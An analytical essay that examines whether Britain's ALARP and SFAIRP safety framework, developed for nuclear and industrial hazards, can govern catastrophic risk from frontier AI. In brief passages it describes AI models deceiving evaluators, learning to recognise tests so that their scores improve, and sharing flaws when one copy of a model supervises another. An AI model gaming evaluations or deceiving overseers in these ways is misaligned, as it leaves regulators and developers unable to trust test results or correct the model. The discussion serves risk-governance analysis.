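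HSE does not let a company rely on cost-benefit analysis alone, or use it to undermine existing standards and good practice. It also expects the company to vary its assumptions and show how the result changes, especially if it wants to reject a measure. ONR's October 2025 guide for its inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, describes the test as "primarily a qualitative one". A company must explain what more it could do to reduce the risk, and why doing it would be grossly disproportionate.

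HSE reported in 1992 that its nuclear inspectors had found "only a limited use" for quantified cost-benefit analysis when deciding what to require in the design of a power station. They had trouble accurately estimating the probabilities and consequences of accidents, especially rare and severe ones. They also rarely ordered a particular piece of equipment. More often they told designers that a problem needed solving, and the designers solved it along with the rest of the design, so nobody could isolate the cost of the safety requirement.

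HSE pointed out that a regulator depends partly on the industry for its cost figures, which the industry may exaggerate. It also warned that combining every effect into one sum could give "spurious precision" and leave the public facing an "impenetrable 'black box'". Still, it thought the choice was usually easier than these problems suggest, because the cost of extra safety often jumps at some point while the benefit drops. A rough comparison is then enough to show where to stop adding safety measures.

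ONR limits what a company may count against a safety measure. The company may count the cost of buying and installing the measure, and profit lost while the plant is closed. It may not argue that it cannot afford the measure, since ONR applies the same standard to large and small firms. ONR also says it has no legal authority to weigh national considerations such as decarbonisation or "keeping the lights on". The social value of the activity therefore plays little part in the test. The Taskforce's proposal to consider whether a measure would prevent a desirable activity would have changed that.

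#### Good practice

Companies usually avoid the calculation by following good practice. ONR distinguishes "good" practice, which is enough to make the risk ALARP in similar circumstances, from "best" practice, which goes beyond what the law requires. It ranks sources of good practice by the weight they would probably carry in court, with approved codes of practice first, followed by regulators' guidance, other written standards, and the unwritten habits of an industry. No law obliges a company to follow good practice as such, so it may do something else if it can show that the risk is still ALARP. A court makes the final decision.

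For a new or unusual hazard, ONR treats good practice as only a starting point. The company must also assess the possible measures from first principles, starting with the safest, and record why it rejected any of them. Frontier AI, which lacks settled good practice, would count as such a hazard.

Regulators can also require too much when they rely on good practice. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce describes how Hitachi-GE submitted an established reactor design with the spent fuel pool on an upper floor. Some inspectors objected, citing a 30-centimetre limit on lifting heights at Sizewell B, a reactor of a fundamentally different design. One alternative would have needed a 230-metre ramp. The regulator eventually accepted the original design, after much delay and expense. The Taskforce argues that each new plant adds to what inspectors expect of the next, without a matching increase in risk.

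### Does the law require numbers?

Miller rejects most of the framework described so far. On his reading of British law, a company must identify foreseeable hazards, assess their possible consequences and take every reasonably practicable measure to control them. It does not have to quantify a risk, rank it or place it in a "tolerable" or "broadly acceptable" region. He thinks engineers misread Asquith's word "computation", which Asquith used long before commercial computing, and that HSE's 2001 document reinforced the mistake. The only safety regulations that required quantification, which covered offshore oil and gas, dropped that requirement in 2005.

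ONR partly agrees, and tells its inspectors that the legal duty is separate from the tolerability framework. A company can therefore satisfy ALARP by taking every reasonably practicable measure and still pose an unacceptable risk. It can also breach the duty when its risk is broadly acceptable, if it has failed to take a cheap precaution.

Miller's more radical claim is that nobody can estimate the probability of a rare industrial disaster. He distinguishes statistics, which need a large and representative sample, from prediction, which he regards as guesswork. Road deaths happen often enough for statistics. Explosions at a particular kind of chemical plant do not. He identifies eight errors in the computer models that analysts use instead:

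- Because major accidents are rare, the models borrow data from minor ones, such as small leaks, which have different causes.
- They treat correlation as cause. For example, they link accidents to types of equipment, although equipment failure causes few major accidents.
- Once analysts remove the unrepresentative data, too little remains to show any difference between, for example, a pump and a pipe.
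- The models multiply probabilities together as if the events were independent, when one fault may cause several failures.
- They apply an industry's average to a particular site, even when inspectors already know that the site has unusual problems.
- They reverse conditional probabilities. Records may show how often an exploding plant was starting up, but not how often a plant that is starting up explodes.
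- They assume that rare events follow a normal distribution, which may badly misrepresent the extremes.
- They turn conditions that develop over time, such as a hidden fault, into fixed probabilities.

His best evidence for the size of these errors is a 2002 comparison, sponsored by HSE, in which different consultants' predictions of risk varied by four orders of magnitude. An error of that size would outweigh any disproportion factor. In the railway example above, if the expected deaths were overestimated tenfold, the true benefit would be £1 million, and even a disproportion factor of 10 would not oblige the railway to buy the £31 million system.

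Miller also argues that a proper cost-benefit analysis must allow for the whole range of possible frequencies. He claims that once errors exceed an order of magnitude, the calculation would make every safety measure compulsory. The lognormal figures above show that this does not follow. Wide uncertainty can multiply the expected benefit by 2.7 or by 50, but the benefit remains finite, and a measure that costs 1,000 times its estimated benefit would still fail the test. His conclusion would follow only if the distribution had much heavier tails, and he does not show that this is true of industrial risks.

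#### The well-reasoned argument

Miller proposes a "well-reasoned argument" in place of prediction. The company would set out the foreseeable hazards at every stage of a plant's life and what each could do. It would show that it has removed or reduced the sources of danger where it can, and that the remaining barriers work in each relevant scenario and do not share a common weakness. It would also follow good practice and reject a precaution only if the cost is greatly disproportionate, judged by logic or by society's expectations.

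He illustrates this with an explosion at Esso's Longford gas plant in Australia, which killed two people. A pump stopped, part of the plant became very cold, and restarting the pump fractured the brittle metal. A more expensive metal would have made such a fracture virtually impossible, but Esso relied on operating procedures instead. Miller argues that to justify that choice, Esso would have needed to trace how staff might make each mistake and show that independent barriers would stop it. Esso could not have learned anything about this pump and these operators from an average rate of human error.

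The method does not always lead to more spending. Miller has used it to argue against extra radar on offshore platforms, because dividing the job of watching for ships between two teams could leave each relying on the other. He expects a court to recognise a truly unreasonable precaution without any calculation. His example is building a nuclear power station so deep underground that it could not hurt anyone.

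Miller also reviews 13 well-known accidents, including Chernobyl, Bhopal and Ladbroke Grove, and judges that numerical prediction would have been useless in three and harmful in the other ten. This is poor evidence for abandoning numerical prediction, because a sample made up only of disasters cannot include an accident that a numerical analysis helped to prevent. He also assessed the cases himself, with hindsight, and in some he had to guess whether anyone had used such an analysis.

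#### The case for quantification

The law leaves more room for probability than Miller suggests. Lord Jauncey included likelihood among the factors to be weighed, and an employer that cannot compare two likelihoods will struggle to apply his test. Miller's own method relies on such comparisons. He would let a company dismiss an explosion that requires a large pipe to burst, the wind to blow in an unlikely direction and the shutdown system to fail, provided that these events are independent. To dismiss it is to judge that the combined probability is very low. Leaving out the number makes that judgment harder to check, though it avoids giving a false impression of accuracy.

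The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce draws the opposite lesson from the same system. It found that nuclear companies often calculate how much a measure would reduce risk but rarely analyse the cost, and that most ALARP arguments are qualitative. In its view, this leads to waste because a company without figures cannot easily resist a cautious inspector. During one assessment, Hitachi-GE added expensive filters to a reactor's ventilation. The filters reduced emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, by contrast, saved about £94 million by arguing for less demanding earthquake protection on a new facility.

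These examples show that vague arguments can be expensive. They do not answer Miller's complaint about rare disasters, because routine emissions are easy to measure and the Taskforce was asked to make nuclear projects faster and cheaper. ONR takes a position between the two. It considers probabilistic assessment appropriate for complex, dangerous plants, alongside non-probabilistic engineering analysis, and it tells inspectors not to accept a cost-benefit analysis on its own. This is the most defensible of the three positions, because an estimate can show which failures matter most even when it is too unreliable to settle whether a plant is safe enough.

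### Vagueness, openness and morality

Robert Melchers, an Australian engineer, objected more broadly in *On the ALARP approach to risk management* (2001) that ALARP is vague, and he questioned how open it is to the public and whether it is moral. All three points are still at issue in the regulators' own texts.

The vagueness is deliberate. HSE explained in 1992 that neither it nor the industry wanted a fixed multiplier, because both saw drawbacks in regulating by arbitrary numbers. HSE also notes that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on which factors make a disproportion gross. A flexible test suits an inspector who knows the plant and can ask questions, but it is a serious weakness if nobody has the expertise or authority to challenge the company's answer. The Taskforce's account suggests that the vagueness may also lead companies to spend too much, since many would rather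 add a precaution than risk a dispute with the regulator.

Openness is harder to secure when a company and its inspector reach the decision in private. Numbers help outsiders only if they can see the assumptions behind them. Miller says replacing predictions with written reasons improved his own discussions with regulators, because the regulators could follow the argument and suggest changes. But a regulator can read the argument without the people at risk ever seeing it, and the *Edwards* test does not require the company to consult them.

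The moral objection is that ALARP trades lives for money. HSE conceded that no sum could compensate someone for their own death. The official value refers to small changes in risk across a large population, which people do accept in return for money or convenience. HSE also recognised that cost-benefit analysis ignores who gains and who loses. It cited the French electricity company EDF, which addressed this by offering cheaper power and subsidised amenities to communities near its nuclear stations. ALARP does not require such compensation. Gross disproportion makes harm to the neighbours less likely, but it is still unfair that they bear the risk left after the company has paid for precautions.

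### Are SFAIRP and ALARP the same test?

British regulators treat ALARP and "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP) as equivalent because, in HSE's words, both "call for the same tests to be applied". ONR repeats this in its 2026 consultation draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, but adds that legal proceedings should use the statute's wording.

Richard Robinson and Gaye Francis, two Australian safety engineers, argue that ALARP and SFAIRP lead to different ways of working. In their account, an engineer following ALARP starts with the hazard, estimates the risk, compares it with a target and looks for further precautions until the risk is low enough. An engineer following SFAIRP starts by listing every practicable precaution, then asks whether there is a good reason to leave any out. Neither approach demands unlimited spending. Australia's rail safety regulator,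 ONRSR, explains in *Meaning of duty to ensure safety so far as is reasonably practicable* (2021) that the statutory duties "do not require safety at any cost".

The difference appears once a company has met its target. Say a plant's risk is 1 in 2 million a year, below HSE's broadly acceptable level, and a £500 alarm would halve that risk. An engineer working towards a target has no reason to consider the alarm, but one who starts from the available precautions will find it and would struggle to justify leaving it out.

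The Australian criticism is mistaken about British doctrine. The duty to reduce risk continues below every target, and ONR asks what more the company could do, which is the question Robinson and Francis want engineers to start with. The criticism is more accurate about practice, since the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce found that companies and inspectors treat ONR's numerical benchmarks as real targets.

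The Taskforce went further, recommending that ministers direct ONR to deem any risk at or below the broadly acceptable level to be ALARP, unless there are "strong and compelling reasons to the contrary". The UK government has instead asked its expert panel to clarify what it expects of companies when risks are that low. If ministers adopted the Taskforce's recommendation, ALARP in the nuclear sector would become much more like the target-based procedure that Robinson and Francis criticise.

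### Which readings the objections to AI use depend on

The objection that nobody knows how often AI catastrophes happen is most damaging when ALARP is treated as a calculation. The railway's verdict depended on an estimate of five deaths, and an AI company has no comparable record on which to base an estimate. Under ONR's qualitative reading, the company would still have to say what more it could do and why it should not do it. It might struggle to justify not doing more, since it would need to show that the cost is grossly disproportionate to a risk it cannot measure. The burden of proof in *Edwards* implies that this ignorance should count against the company.

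Objections about the pace of AI change are strongest if ALARP means complying with established good practice. They are weaker against Miller's well-reasoned argument or the Australian version of SFAIRP, which both focus on a particular system's hazards and precautions. Someone would still have to repeat the assessment as the system changed.

The objection that HSE's limits protect one person at a time challenges the tolerability framework but not the statutory duty, because the duty contains no numerical limit and covers everyone the activity exposes to risk.

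Objections to pricing human extinction apply to disproportion factors as well as to cost-benefit analysis, because a disproportion factor only multiplies a price that someone has already chosen. Feakins and colleagues hoped that a developer could use gross disproportion to decide when it may deploy a model despite a small existential risk. ONR's separation of ALARP from tolerability is a problem for that proposal, because a developer that took every reasonably practicable precaution would satisfy ALARP, but somebody would still have to decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

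Objections about who makes that decision depend partly on what counts as a sacrifice. Under ONR's reading, an AI company could count the revenue it would lose by delaying a model, but it could not weigh the model's promised benefits to medicine or the economy against the danger. Under the Taskforce's broader test of proportionality, the company could argue that a precaution would prevent a desirable activity, and the regulator or court would have to judge how desirable the activity was.

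## Can a tolerability limit be applied without frequency data?

A regulator can apply a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year without an exact estimate of the risk, as long as all defensible estimates fall on the same side of the limit. If they fall on both sides, the regulator cannot tell whether the risk exceeds it. The objection is that defensible estimates of catastrophic AI risk do fall on both sides, because AI developers lack the failure records that nuclear engineers use to build their estimates.

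### How nuclear engineers get an estimate

Serious reactor accidents are too rare to give a reliable frequency, so analysts estimate their likelihood from records of smaller, more common failures. They list the "initiating events" that could start an accident, such as a pump failure, and draw a tree of the sequences that might follow each one. They then give each step a probability and multiply the probabilities along each sequence. The analysis of a single design includes many thousands of these sequences.

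HSE gave a simplified example. Suppose the main pumps that supply water to a reactor's boilers fail about once in 100 years, judging by similar systems elsewhere. The reactor should then shut itself down, and the shutdown system has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing when the reactor needs it. The chance of both failures is:

1/100 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 million a year.

Assessors used the same figure as a working limit on how likely any single sequence of events leading to a serious release of radioactivity should be.

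The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. A power cut could stop two electric pumps at once, so an assessor might ask for one electric pump and one driven by steam.

Even in nuclear power, some failures were hard to fit into this method. Analysts had good data on slips, which people make in many jobs, but too little on serious misunderstandings, like the one at Three Mile Island in 1979, when operators misread the signals and turned off the emergency cooling. HSE explained in 1992 that nobody could test software on every combination of inputs. For a program designed for a single task and kept as simple as possible, the best anyone could justifiably claim was one failure in 10,000 demands. British designs therefore had to back up a computerised protection system with a simpler, hardwired one.

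### What frontier AI lacks

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains that analysts cannot divide a neural network into components like pumps and valves, look up how often each one fails and combine the results. The network's way of making decisions emerged from training, is hard to inspect, and may change with further training. The network may also fail in ways that analysts did not include in the fault tree.

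The difficulty therefore begins before analysts try to estimate frequencies. Probabilistic risk assessment assumes that they can specify most failures in advance. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) calls this assumption a poor fit for AI without significant adaptation, partly because a language model can fail in ways that hide the error.

A reactor harms people when it breaks, but Wisakanto and colleagues argue that an AI system's great competence at something harmful can create larger risks than its failure to do what the designers intended. For example, a model that gives a terrorist accurate instructions for making a virus has not malfunctioned. The likelihood of a resulting attack depends on who wants to carry it out and what other obstacles they face, and records of equipment failures don't cover either.

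Safeguards that rely on copies of the same model are also not independent. All copies have the same parameters, so they share the same flaws. If a company uses one copy to supervise another, a single flaw can make both fail, much as one power failure can stop two pumps on the same supply.

Developers do have test results, but these may provide little information about the risk. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, made this argument about the first version of Anthropic's safety policy, which the company has since replaced. She treated the policy as a measurement model, in which evaluators infer catastrophic risk, which nobody can observe, from an AI model's abilities and its behaviour under attack by testers. A measurement model needs validity (it measures the intended thing) and reliability (different evaluators get the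 same answer), and Kasirzadeh doubted that the policy had either.

Two of her reasons apply directly to a numerical limit. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, and people may use the model very differently after release. The policy also assessed one model at a time, so several models that each passed could together exceed the limit. She recommended that, until evaluation improves, companies classify models as more dangerous than the evidence strictly implies, test them for longer and release them in stages.

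Training may make the test results even less informative. A former ExxonMobil engineer made this point in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a December 2025 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity. Reliability engineers distinguish evident failures, such as a flat tyre, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare, which the driver discovers only when another tyre goes flat. If developers catch a model deceiving them in a test and train it until it passes, they may have made it honest, or they may have taught it to recognise tests. In the second case, the test scores improve even though the training has turned an evident failure into a hidden one.

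### What an accident-free record can prove

If analysts cannot build an estimate from parts, they might instead wait to see whether an accident happens, and they can calculate how long they would have to wait.

Let p be the chance of an accident in one year of running one system, and suppose that each year is independent of the others. The chance of n years without an accident is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, analysts need a clean record so long that it would happen at most 5% of the time if the rate were p:

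(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ 3/p, approximately.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996.

| Yearly limit | Where the limit comes from | Accident-free system-years required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | HSE's limit for workers | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | HSE's limit for the public | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for new nuclear stations | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | Broadly acceptable level | 3 million |

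A single accident raises the requirement for the public limit from 30,000 system-years to about 47,000.

Suppose developers had run 100 different frontier models for three years each without a catastrophe. Those 300 system-years would rule out only a yearly rate above 1 in 100, which is a hundred times higher than HSE's limit for the public. Counting every running copy of a model as a separate system would produce a much larger total, but the copies share their flaws, so a million of them running for a year are closer to one observation than to a million. The formula also assumes that the hazard stays the same, but developers replace their models every few months.

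### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

A developer might instead present a theoretical argument that its system is safe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, identify a problem with any such argument that ends in a very small probability. An expert who calculates a one in a billion chance of disaster has really calculated the chance of disaster if the argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument is sound. The full probability is:

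P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose an expert puts the chance of disaster at 1 in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the expert's argument contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does, then the overall risk is about 1 in a million. That is about a thousand times the expert's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error.

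A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw in the expert's work is a low estimate. One statistical analysis suggested that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Experts also make mistakes when the stakes are high. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because its designers had left out the contribution of one form of lithium.

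The clearest mistake Ord and colleagues describe is in a safety analysis of a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States. Some people feared that its collisions could create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. An influential analysis put the chance below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The analysis had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step implies a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere. It did contain a flaw, which nobody noticed until the collider had been running for five years. It argued that collisions were safe because cosmic rays have caused similar ones for billions of years without destroying the Earth or the stars we can see. But people can only live on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. The corrected estimate was even lower, below 1 in a trillion per year, so a flawed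 safety argument does not necessarily mean that the machine is dangerous. The same bias would affect using humanity's survival so far as evidence that extinction is unlikely, since an extinction would leave nobody to record it.

Suppose an AI developer argues that the yearly chance of its model causing a catastrophe is one in a million. The regulator thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that the argument is unsound, and that the risk would then be 1 in 100. The total risk is about 1 in 1,000, ten times HSE's limit for the public. Refining the developer's figure from one in a million to one in a billion would barely change that total. The developer would do better to find a second argument that does not depend on the first. If that argument also has a 1 in 10 chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is 1 in 100, and the total risk falls to about 1 in 10,000. Ord and colleagues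 praise a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider for layering its arguments in this way, so that each covers the failure of the one before.

This correction matters only for low estimates. If someone estimates a risk at 10%, allowing for mistakes might change it to 10.001%. Possible errors in the model therefore weaken a claim that AI is safe much more than a claim that it is dangerous.

### What the experts estimate

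The remaining source of numbers is expert opinion. In 2023 researchers surveyed 2,778 people who work on AI and asked 1,321 of them for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because some respondents gave very high figures. The organisers repeated the survey in 2024, but in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed the results as coming soon.

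Other groups give very different answers. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk had a mean estimate of 50.5% before the speakers began, though they had chosen to attend and answered a slightly different question. Specialists and people with strong forecasting records took part in an earlier forecasting contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Their estimates of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37%, even after excluding the top and bottom 5% of answers and the seven people who said zero. The top of this range is almost 400,000 times the bottom. HSE's public limit, added up over the same period, is about 0.8%, well inside the range.

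*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the question from the 2023 survey. Their answers are weak evidence about the risk, because language models learn from what people have written about it.

The wording of the survey questions makes the numbers even harder to compare with a limit. The 2023 question gave no time period. An estimate of 5% spread evenly over a century is 1 in 2,000 a year, but over a decade it is 1 in 200 a year. Surveys also cover different events. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which draws on a panel of AI experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public, concerns a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's population. Humanity could permanently lose control to AI without such a catastrophe, or could recover from one.

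The engineer writing for MIRI thinks the lack of frequency data matters little, because industrial assessors usually sort risks by order of magnitude and need only the right category. In oil refining, the highest risk that companies routinely accept from a single source is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death per year. NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a mission, but the crew agree to it. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton decided he would leave if the chance of igniting the atmosphere exceeded 3 in a million. The survey's 5% is about four orders of magnitude higher than Compton's limit, so the engineer concludes that a mature industry would stop work at once.

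As the essay acknowledges, 5% is the total risk from a whole field, whereas industrial limits apply to one project for one year. Spread over 50 years and shared equally among ten developers, 5% becomes 1 in 10,000 per developer per year, which is HSE's limit for a single plant. The comparison with Compton is stronger, because he was considering the total risk of a single decision, and the survey figure could be a thousand times too high and still exceed his threshold. So the engineer's conclusion is fairly robust if society adopts Compton's standard, but under the British limit it depends on how the risk is divided. It also depends on taking the surveys seriously, and AI researchers have no record of successful forecasts about extinction to judge them by.

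### How much nuclear engineers knew about their worst accidents

Nuclear regulators also set limits for accidents they had hardly any data on. In 1988 HSE put the chance of plant failures causing an uncontrolled release from a reactor at about 1 in a million a year. It allowed for human behaviour and other factors that nobody could quantify, and concluded that the true figure was between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000. In 1992 it wrote that better methods now covered many of those factors, and judged that the chance of a large release was well below 1 in 100,000. It still warned readers not to take such numbers literally. A calculated risk of 1 in a million meant only that an accident was about a hundred times less likely than a familiar danger such as dying on the roads.

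The formula in *Probing the Improbable* would give HSE's upper figure if there were a 1 in 100 chance that the reactor analysis was badly wrong and, in that case, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a release each year. Someone with less confidence in the analysis would want an allowance larger than a factor of ten. Miller considers such predictions guesswork and would reject the calculation.

The historical record does not show whether nuclear reactors meet the American limit for serious core damage, which is 1 in 10,000 a year for each reactor. The world's nuclear power stations have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, with three famous accidents that melted reactor cores: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At the limit, 20,000 reactor-years would produce two accidents on average, and three or more about a third of the time. The record therefore fits the limit, but it does not rule out a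 rate three times as high, at which three accidents or fewer would happen about 15% of the time. This comparison is crude because it combines old and new reactors from countries with different rules. But even without the three accidents, the industry would not have the 30,000 accident-free reactor-years that the formula requires.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) uses a similar point to defend reasoning about AI risk without good data. Engineers warned NASA against launching the space shuttle Challenger before it exploded in 1986, and they had no large statistical trials to draw on either. Risk managers often have to use imprecise and contested probabilities taken from experts' qualitative judgments. When a choice is unavoidable, doing nothing is also an option with its own risks, so they must use whatever evidence there is. On this view, AI differs from engineering only in degree.

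But the difference in degree is very large. The Challenger engineers knew which seal worried them and had seen damage to it on earlier flights. HSE could defend a tenfold allowance because it was based on thousands of calculated sequences, many of them supported by equipment records. With AI catastrophe, almost the whole estimate consists of factors that nobody can quantify, so there is no calculated figure to multiply by ten. The nuclear precedent shows that a regulator can use a limit with poor data, but not that it can use one with hardly any.

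### Risk models for AI

Some researchers are trying to fill this gap by adapting probabilistic risk assessment. Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to trace how a model's abilities, its knowledge and the access people have given it might each lead to harm. Assessors also work backwards from possible disasters to the conditions that would allow them. They place each risk in bands of likelihood and severity, typically an order of magnitude wide, and record the evidence and assumptions behind their choice. A workbook then combines the results into a report card. For steps that depend on how society responds, such as a government's reaction to a cyber-attack, assessors will mostly rely on structured expert judgment.

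Broad bands reflect uncertainty better than precise figures do, but the uncertainty grows when analysts multiply them. Suppose a path to catastrophe has five steps, and each probability could be ten times too high or too low. If all the errors went the same way, the result could be wrong by a factor of 100,000. Independent errors would partly cancel, but the result would still be uncertain by a factor of about 170 in either direction. A risk calculated at 1 in 100,000 a year could then be between 1 in 590 and 1 in 17 million, so analysts could not tell whether it was above or below HSE's limit.

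Researchers have got further with this method on cybercrime than on catastrophic risks. Ziosi and colleagues describe a related approach that has been applied to nine models of cyber-attack. Analysts choose a typical attack, such as ransomware against small businesses, and divide it into steps. They estimate how the attack would go without AI, then use an AI model's test results and other indicators to estimate how much AI changes each step. They have a baseline because criminals were already attacking companies before AI could help them. Loss of control has no such history, and Ziosi and colleagues found little research that measured or estimated frontier AI risks at all.

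*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) argues that detailed, quantified scenarios should be central to managing advanced AI, but accepts that AI risk modelling is under-developed, partly for technical reasons. These models may well improve. Ord and colleagues suggest that if a model of catastrophic risk also predicts smaller and more frequent accidents, analysts can check those predictions against what happens. If a model correctly predicted the cost of AI-assisted ransomware, we would have reason to trust it somewhat more about an attack on a power grid, but little reason to trust it more about an AI system that resists human control, because that danger has different causes.

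### What HSE does when nobody can estimate the likelihood

HSE's 2001 guidance sets out what to do when conventional risk assessment fails. The more uncertain the likelihood of an event, the more weight HSE gives to its consequences. When the likelihood is extremely uncertain, HSE assumes that the event will happen and considers only how bad it would be. When the consequences are uncertain instead, it assigns plausible ones to the hazard. If both are uncertain, it works with scenarios, from the most likely bad outcome to the worst possible one.

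HSE added that in many cases in safety regulation, the potential severity of harm, "rather than the probability", is the dominant consideration. Its example was the release of genetically modified organisms, where the nature and scale of the risks were very uncertain. This is a close precedent for AI because genetically modified organisms can also spread beyond anyone's control, and regulators had to write rules for them without a record of disasters. Britain allowed work with them but required high standards of control and good practice that kept up with the science.

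Assuming the worst could justify forbidding anything, since someone can always imagine a catastrophe. HSE prevents this by asking for good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, even if it is unlikely. The reason may be evidence, a resemblance to something known to be dangerous, or a sound theoretical explanation that has survived peer review where necessary. People can dispute whether AI extinction scenarios meet this test, but the published arguments for them are at least the kind of theoretical explanation HSE had in mind. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers the same worry by pointing out that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny.

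HSE also does not accept a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, though it allows that a thorough search that keeps finding nothing may provide some evidence of safety. A developer that has searched thoroughly for dangerous behaviour and found none is therefore in a better position than one that has not looked.

Regulators can draw a line between tolerable and unacceptable risk without knowing the probability of harm. For most toxic chemicals, HSE could not say how likely a given exposure was to cause cancer or asthma, so it used the dose as a stand-in for the risk. Under the rules of the time, it set a maximum concentration in workplace air, at the lowest level that was reasonably practicable for the work where exposure was hardest to control. Exposure above that level was unacceptable, and even below it, employers had to reduce exposure as far as was reasonably practicable.

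Some limits concern a hazard's design. HSE wrote that it would not license the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, because under certain conditions a loss of liquid coolant could speed up the nuclear reaction, which would boil off more coolant. Inspectors could apply that limit without knowing how often those conditions arose. A rule against giving an AI system unsupervised control of its own training would be similar, since an inspector could check whether a company had broken it without estimating the chance of disaster.

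### Who has to prove what

Without frequency data, the effect of a numerical limit depends on who bears the burden of proof. If a developer had to show that its yearly risk of catastrophe was below 1 in 10,000, it could not do so with any current method, and the limit would amount to a ban until better methods appeared. If a regulator had to show that the risk was above 1 in 10,000 before stopping a developer, it would have to rely mainly on surveys in which experts disagree enormously, and the limit would probably stop nobody. Changing the figure to 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000 would make little difference in either case. The objection therefore succeeds against using HSE's numbers as a pass mark for catastrophic AI risk, because the outcome would depend almost entirely on who had to prove their case.

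The lack of frequency data does much less damage to the rest of the framework than to the tolerability limit. HSE's guidance for uncertain hazards leads to containment, design rules and stand-in limits. AI companies' capability thresholds are already stand-in limits, though weaker than a limit on a toxic chemical. Animal tests and medical records connect a chemical's concentration to harm, and anyone with the right instrument can measure it. The connection between a model's test score and a catastrophe rests on argument, and a model that recognises the test can change its score.

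Numerical limits are also more practical for AI harms that have happened before. A regulator could already set a limit on losses from AI-assisted ransomware, ask developers to estimate how much their models add to these losses, and compare those estimates with the losses that businesses report.

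## Does the framework need a hazard that stays the same?

The ALARP duty applies whether or not the hazard changes. But a company needs evidence to show that it has met the duty, and much of that evidence goes out of date when the hazard changes. The stability objection is that nuclear power stations change slowly enough for inspectors to keep up, while frontier AI changes too quickly. By the time anyone has shown that a model's risk is tolerable, its developer may have replaced the model, or people may be using it in new ways.

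### What a fixed design gives the regulator

Under the system HSE described in 1992, a company needed a licence before it could build a nuclear power station, and inspectors granted one only when the design satisfied them. If the operator later wanted to make a significant modification, the inspectors assessed it in the same way as the original design, so they knew which version of the plant the safety case described.

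A stable design also lets engineers use its past record to predict how often it will fail. If a type of valve has failed once per 1,000 uses over ten years, engineers can expect a similar rate next year, after allowing for wear. Stability also gives them time to develop good practice, because they learn which designs work by watching many similar ones in use.

How long a hazard lasts also affects which precautions ALARP requires. The chlorine company in the earlier example had to spend £300,000 on a sealed building that would protect people for 25 years. If the plant were going to close after one year, the benefit would be £4,000, or £20,000 with a disproportion factor of 5, so the company could refuse to build it. Menon, Bloomfield and Clement point out in *Interpreting ALARP* that a design change may not be reasonably practicable against a short-lived risk, and that official definitions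 of ALARP do not explicitly address risks that vary over time.

A developer that replaces its model every six months could use this reasoning to avoid expensive precautions. The argument would be weak if the precaution also protected people from later models, as a monitoring system might. Menon and colleagues give the similar example of a software-checking tool that may cost too much for one system but be worth buying for several.

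### How frontier AI changes

In July 2025, the best AI score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, was about 5%. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores are 14 months apart, whereas full safety reviews of a British nuclear site are typically ten years apart.

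Abilities more dangerous than mathematics have also advanced. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra, given suitable tools and access, could find new weaknesses in a wide range of well-defended computer systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human help. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

A model's abilities and safeguards can also change after release. Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that this can weaken its safeguards. A nuclear operator needs permission for significant modifications, but the developer of an open-weight model may not know when others modify it. Of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed, only Meta had committed to scanning for new kinds of risk after deployment.

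The hazard also changes as attackers respond to defences. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a standard for preventing people from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic expects to meet this standard continuously, but says it cannot guarantee that because attackers keep adapting. Nuclear sites also have to resist saboteurs, but much of the data for nuclear risk assessment comes from equipment failures, which do not result from anyone studying the defences.

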